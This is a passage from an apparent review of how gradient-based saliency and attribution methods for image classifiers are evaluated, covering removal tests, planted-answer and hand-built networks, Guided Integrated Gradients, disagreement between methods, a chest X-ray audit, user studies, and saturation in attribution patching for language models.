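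Grad-CAM's results conflict more sharply. It had the best pointing-game result in the table and the worst pixel-flipping scores, worse even than the plain gradient's, yet it did well at patch removal. Because its map is smooth, pixel flipping removes one continuous region, whereas a speckled map scatters the damage over the whole object and its surroundings. A network that has never seen either kind of damage may be disrupted more by the scattered kind. Patch removal largely eliminates this difference because every method has to remove squares of the same size. If this is the reason, pixel flipping without retraining is biased against smooth maps, while ROAR is biased towards them.

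The order also changes with the network. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT did worse than the plain gradient in the pointing game (0.701 against 0.738) but better at pixel flipping, where lower is better (13.05 against 14.47 over the first 5 per cent). Integrated Gradients did the opposite, with 0.770 and 15.39. Both methods use a baseline to deal with saturation, so avoiding saturation cannot by itself explain why DeepLIFT did better than Integrated Gradients at pixel flipping.

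These results may not contradict ROAR, where SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, because the two tests were run differently. The main differences are that ROAR kept the signs when ranking pixels and retrained the network, while the 2026 benchmark ignored the signs and did not retrain. ROAR also compared accuracy after removing as much as 90 per cent of an image, while the 2026 benchmark compared class scores after removing at most 20 per cent. Smaller differences include the number of noisy copies, which was 15 in ROAR and 50 in the 2026 benchmark. ROAR's most damaging comparison was with a random ranking. The 2026 tables have no row for one, so they cannot show whether any of these methods beats chance.

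The 2026 benchmark also comes from the institutions where LRP was developed, and LRP again led at pixel flipping. Favouritism is a less likely explanation, though, because the researchers tuned every adjustable method by the same procedure on 50 separate photographs, and on ResNet-50 LRP's gamma rule also beat the new method they were proposing.

### Planted answers

In a planted-answer test, the researcher designs the data so that only certain features can determine the label, then checks whether the map highlights them. This avoids damaging the image. The DeepLIFT team ran such a test with DNA motifs.

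BlockMNIST, which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with images. Each picture contains a block with a digit and a block with an uninformative pattern, in positions that vary from picture to picture. The plain gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. This extends the finding from the random patch, which always stayed in the corner, to uninformative regions that move. The gradients of adversarially trained networks were better at leaving out the uninformative block.

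In 2022, Zhou and colleagues altered existing datasets by reassigning labels and adding features that predicted the new labels, so that a classifier could be highly accurate only by using the added features. They found several failures in saliency maps on these data. FunnyBirds (2023) uses computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Because a program can redraw a bird without its beak instead of leaving a grey hole in the image, the dataset combines a planted answer with a more natural kind of removal.

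All three rely on a trained network learning what its designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this can fail. They planted relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and trained a network to 100 per cent accuracy. Further tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left the centre dark, so it would have been scored as wrong on a planted-answer test.

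### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by setting the weights themselves. Their main network identifies which colour covers the most pixels in an image of patches of several colours on a plain background. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

The network recognises colours with ReLUs. For whole numbers, the following unit outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

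$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

Subtracting two of these gives a detector for one number, $I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$. A colour detector combines three of them, one each for red, green and blue:

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

It returns 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and that count is the colour's class score. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally. After the softmax, pixels of the chosen colour raise that colour's probability and pixels of the other patch colours lower it, so the correct signs are also known.

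This is hard for gradients because a detector's output peaks at the number it detects. The detector for 5, for example, rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 5, then falls back to 0 between 5 and 6. At 5, the slope is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the plain gradient depends on how the software treats a ReLU at zero, and its sign is meaningless.

Integrated Gradients can in principle recover the right total, because the detector's output rises from 0 at a black baseline to 1 at the target colour. But for the orange (255, 127, 0), the output stays at 0 until the last 1/382 of the path. The 20 to 300 points that usually suffice for a photograph are too far apart to measure such a short rise, so the computed scores would not add up to 1. Checking the sum, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, would reveal the error. Classifying photographs seldom depends on exact colour values, so this example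 is more a stress test than a typical case.

Zhang and colleagues compared each map with the correct answer by measuring how much of its total score fell on relevant pixels, first ignoring signs and then separately for positive and negative contributions. DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for the basic layers, found the right pixels but mixed positive and negative scores among them, even where neighbouring pixels had similar colours, a mistake that would not be visible in an unsigned heatmap.

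Zhang and colleagues also used the network to evaluate the removal tests. They added channels that switch on whenever a pixel has a colour outside the designed set. These channels feed into the counting layers through random connections, which imitates the unpredictable behaviour of a trained network on unfamiliar images. Painting a background pixel in a new colour can then change the output, even though the original pixel had no effect on it. They concluded that the usual removal tests are unreliable in this setting.

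A method that passes their own test on the hand-built network may still fail on a trained one, although failing the test does show that a method is not faithful for all networks of that kind. Counting colours also involves none of the overlapping and redundant features that make a photograph hard to explain.

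## Later methods and how they were tested

New attribution methods kept appearing while researchers were still arguing about how to test the old ones. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and kept 361 on explaining machine learning models. Of these, 312 introduced a method, and the other 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones.

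Of the 312 papers, 58 per cent included a numerical measure of the quality of the explanations, 22 per cent included a user study, and 33 per cent relied on examples alone. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, included domain experts as participants.

A numerical result does not necessarily test faithfulness. In 73 papers the inventors measured only one property, often coherence, which is Nauta and colleagues' term for agreement with what people already believe or expect, and is closer to visual appeal than to faithfulness. The trend was encouraging, though, because the share of papers relying on examples fell over the period, and the number that only applied or evaluated existing methods rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020.

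The count covers decision trees and written explanations as well as heatmaps. It also misses important work on both methods and tests, including *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, because the search was limited to title words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret".

Other reviews give different ratios of methods to evaluations. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey draws on 105 works, of which 56 introduce methods and 20 evaluate them, but they chose works for their role in a taxonomy, so these counts don't cover the whole field. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations. I think that methods were published faster than separate tests up to 2020, but that the more serious problem was that too few people tested newer methods they hadn't developed themselves.

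### Six successors

| Method | Fault named | Change made | Evidence at publication | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (2018) | Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions | Weights positive gradients position by position | Class score with only the highlighted area kept; viewers' ratings | Included in the chest X-ray benchmark, where every method did worse than radiologists |
| XRAI (2019) | Stray pixels in Integrated Gradients maps | Adds up scores within segments of the image | Class score as the highlighted regions are revealed | Best at locating disease in a medical audit, but failed its weight-scrambling test |
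| Expected Gradients (2019) | Dependence on a single baseline | Averages over many baselines drawn from data | Tests that mask features | On simulated DNA, a correction for off-simplex gradients improved its maps |
| Blur IG (2020) | Artefacts in the images along the path | Starts from a blurred image and sharpens it | Comparisons on photographs, retina scans and sound recordings | Mixed results against Integrated Gradients, in a paper that shares an author |
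| Guided IG (2021) | Noise gathered along the straight path | Chooses the path using the network's gradients | Localisation, revealed regions and closed loops | Comparisons in papers proposing rival paths |
| Dual-Evidence Attribution (2026) | Gradients may not show what hiding a region would do | Combines gradients with the effect of masking squares | Deletion, stability and other tests on two datasets | Too recent |

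Two other well-known successors are Score-CAM and FullGrad. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients; it masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and weights that map by the resulting class score. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one heatmap takes hundreds of runs of the network.

FullGrad includes the part of the class score that gradient × input leaves out. In a ReLU network, the score equals the sum of the gradient × input terms plus each bias multiplied by its own gradient, and FullGrad adds both kinds of term to the map. For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the terms add up to the correct output of 1, but FullGrad credits all of it to the outer constant. The input $x$ still gets zero because the function is saturated there.

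Dual-Evidence Attribution, which Sakib and colleagues introduced with their segmentation benchmark, combines a gradient map $A_g$ with a masking map $A_r$:

$$A = 0.65\, A_g (1 + 0.35\, A_r) + 0.35\, A_r$$

Both maps run from 0 to 1. A position with no gradient but the strongest masking effect gets 0.35, so a saturated feature can still appear. A position that is strongest on both maps gets about 1.23. But the method masks one square at a time, so both maps would miss the inputs of the saturated two-input network if they lay in different squares. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed squares can miss thin structures, and they ran no formal significance tests.

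### Guided Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by summing gradients along a straight line of images, but irrelevant pixels have steep gradients in some of those images, which leaves speckle in the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of the same name (Guided IG) that follows a different path.

They first showed how the noise builds up. For one photograph, the output barely changed over the last 70 per cent of the straight path, yet the gradients there stayed large. Miglani and colleagues had measured the same effect in the flat part of the path. Each pixel's stray gradients often don't average out along the path, because gradients at different points tend to point in similar directions.

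Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore wanted a path $\gamma$ that makes the total size of the contributions as small as possible:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_i} \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha$$

Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG takes it one step at a time:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
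2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the tenth with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and add each one's slope times its change to its score.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the photograph.

A small function shows why this can help. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$$

with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$. At either end, changing $x_2$ has no effect, because $x_1(1 - x_1)$ is zero. It matters only while $x_1$ is partly switched on, as in a half-darkened photograph. The straight path passes through those states and gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3. Guided IG sees a slope of 0 for $x_2$ at the start and moves it first, at no cost. It then moves $x_1$, and the scores are 1 and 0.

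The same rule can give a score of zero to an input that matters. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + 0.01 x_1$ with the same two points. The output rises from 0 to 1.01, but without $x_2$ it would reach only 0.01. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Guided IG again moves $x_2$ first, while its slope is zero, and gives all 1.01 to $x_1$. A feature that affects the output only in combination with another can therefore get no credit just because its slope was smaller at the baseline.

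Kapishnikov and colleagues limit how far the path can stray from the straight line by adding anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. They say they do this because a long detour may cross very unnatural images and takes more computation. Anchors also reduce the problem described above. With one anchor at the midpoint, the scores for the second function become 0.76 and 0.25. With more anchors, the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients.

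Guided IG keeps completeness, implementation invariance and a form of symmetry. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients, which cover only paths chosen independently of the network. The impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to Guided IG. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's start and end values, so Guided IG and Integrated Gradients give identical scores.

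### How well the guided path did

Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared Guided IG with Integrated Gradients on closed loops. Each loop went from a photograph to one random point, then to another, and back to the photograph. They added up each pixel's scores over the three legs and argued that the correct total is zero, because the loop ends where it began. Over 10,000 loops, Guided IG's mean squared error was 19 to 28 per cent of Integrated Gradients', depending on the network.

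This supports the claim that the guided path gathers less stray attribution, but the test favours any method that keeps its scores small, as Guided IG is built to do. A simpler loop, from one point to another and straight back, would reverse the result. Integrated Gradients always gives each feature a total of zero on this loop because it retraces the same line, whereas Guided IG can return by a different route. For $x_1 x_2 + 0.01x_1$, Guided IG's round-trip totals are about 0.51 for $x_1$ and −0.51 for $x_2$.

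The paper also measured localisation. The figures below give the probability that a pixel inside the area human annotators marked ranks higher than one outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. All the methods that need a baseline used a black one.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
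| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

Guided IG with 20 anchors beat Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. Without anchors, it did worse than an edge detector on the retina scans. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM and the older combination of SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients both beat Guided IG alone. The paper's claim that Guided IG outperforms related methods in nearly every experiment therefore depends on which methods count as related. The edge detector also beat Integrated Gradients on Open Images, even though it doesn't use the model at all, so a high score on this measure may not mean that a map is faithful to the model.

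Another test did use the network, revealing only the regions that a map ranked highest and recording how quickly the network's confidence in its answer recovered. On the Inception network, Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546, Integrated Gradients 0.499 and Grad-CAM 0.739. This test gives better evidence of faithfulness than the localisation figures, though partly revealed photographs are again unlike the training data. The measure came from the XRAI paper, which shares some authors with the Guided IG paper.

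### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Nearly all of them thought that the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

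Krishna and colleagues then used four datasets to measure how much six methods disagreed. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, and LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. For a news classifier, typically fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank under two methods. For ImageNet photographs, the pixel scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90.

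On the tables of personal data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Only the second pair multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. As in the investment example, the two pairs measure different things, so much of the disagreement need not mean that any method has failed, but a user who treats the methods as interchangeable will be misled.

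Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and asked which explanation they would rely on. There were 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers), roughly half of them academics, and each compared five pairs. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The researchers picked pairs with varying levels of agreement, so the study shows how people handle conflicting explanations but not how often they encounter them.

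Boggust and colleagues held nine interviews with users, including radiologists and computational biologists, and likewise found that they had tended to choose methods by popularity or familiarity. They propose a standard summary card for each method, covering test results and practical matters such as whether repeated runs give the same map and how much the map depends on the method's settings. One radiologist worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at a value tuned on research images. For example, a default black baseline could hide the dark pixels that mark a fracture on an X-ray.

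*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may reduce confusion for users, but methods can agree and still be unfaithful. On the saturated one-ReLU function, for example, the plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP all give $x$ zero attribution.

### An audit on chest X-rays

The chest X-ray benchmark described under Grad-CAM compared maps with radiologists. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on classifiers for collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They checked whether the maps located the disease, and also whether they changed when the weights were scrambled and stayed similar when the network was retrained or replaced with one of a different architecture. Every method failed at least one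 check.

They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map marks the diseased pixels and few others. They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to locate the disease and with the average of the disease outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
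|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI located disease better than the average map on either dataset. The average map was made without using the patient's X-ray. This test measures localisation rather than faithfulness, but Arun and colleagues point out that clinical researchers do use the maps to find abnormalities.

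A method passed the scrambling test if its maps for the trained and scrambled networks were less alike than its maps for two random patients. XRAI failed on both datasets, probably because it divides the X-ray into segments using the image alone, so the outlines of the segments stay the same when the weights are scrambled. This segmentation also made its maps tidy and accurate on average.

Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed the original randomisation tests badly. This may be because of how the pass threshold was set. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that copies the image would give similar maps for different patients, and the threshold would be easy to get under. I would not take this result as showing that the method is faithful.

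Retraining the same architecture changed SmoothGrad's maps the most, with a structural similarity of 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, at 0.64 and 0.84. Low repeatability is a practical problem for a hospital that updates its software, even if each map is faithful to its own network.

### Whether maps help people

Helping people notice when a network is wrong would be a reason to use attribution maps even without a perfect test of faithfulness. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether the maps do this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They used ordinary ImageNet classification and the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, with both natural photographs and ones altered to fool the network. Overall, the maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training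 images. On the dog breeds, people who worked with the network and its maps did worse than the network alone.

The automatic measures that researchers use to rank maps also correlated poorly with how well people and the network performed together. This is awkward because the field mostly reports such measures. However, measures of faithfulness and usefulness need not agree, since a person may misread a correct map.

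In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people catch a network that has learned the wrong thing. They placed every bird in the training pictures against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers showed people the network's maps and asked them to rate how willing they were to recommend it, where lower meant less willing. The median ratings were 2 with the plain gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Although the maps contained a clue to the fault, some people still recommended the network, and users rejected it less firmly than they rejected models with other planted faults.

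This setup also makes the test easier, because the researchers already knew which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which Adebayo also worked on, argues that finding an unknown misleading signal is harder. But it cites several cases in which explanations showed that a model relied on such signals, as the maps of the doctor and nurse classifier did for Grad-CAM's inventors.

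It also cites a study in which people struggled to find the mistakes of a model that predicted house prices, even though the model was linear and they could see its coefficients. Those coefficients are a perfectly faithful account of the model, so we cannot determine from a disappointing user study alone whether the map was wrong or the person could not use it.

### Cheap methods and expensive tests

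Methods multiplied faster than tests partly because trying a method takes much less work than testing one. Anyone with a trained network can try SmoothGrad in a few lines of code, and Guided IG needs about as many gradient computations as Integrated Gradients, although it cannot run the steps for one image in parallel. The ROAR experiments, by contrast, took about 2,700 training runs. It was reasonable to try easy fixes before anyone had settled how to judge them, but less reasonable to present them as improvements in faithfulness.

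Researchers who proposed later methods often reported more than example images. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared Guided IG with an edge detector and reported the settings in which Guided IG did worse. Sakib and colleagues published results for each image and described their method as a trade-off.

Two open-source toolkits from the early 2020s, Quantus and OpenXAI, have also made testing easier by collecting many of the tests described in the last two sections. Researchers no longer have to write each test themselves, which reduces the differences in implementation that made earlier results hard to compare. They still have to choose among tests that rank the methods differently.

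Some evidence suggests that a well-designed test can predict usefulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a set of faithfulness tests, called trend tests, and a model with a known misleading correlation. In the tests, a squared version of SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients looked like the most promising method for exposing that correlation, and the paper reports that the debugging experiment supported this result. The result comes from one constructed model and needs to be weighed against the poor correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found.

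### Saturation in language models

Saturation also affects research on language models, where gradient estimates are easier to check. In activation patching, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from another prompt and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, so attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the two activations. The estimate can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a model divides its attention between two words, and the weight on the first is the sigmoid of a number $z$. At $z = 6$, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If the other prompt would give $z = -6$, the weight would fall by 0.995, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.03. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP*, which recomputes the attention weights instead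 of relying on their slopes, and Hanna and colleagues averaged gradients along a path, much as Integrated Gradients does. Researchers can check the results of either method by patching the highest-ranked components directly and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. The combination of activations may still be unusual, but each patched value comes from a real run of the model, whereas a grey square used to cover part of a photograph is artificial.
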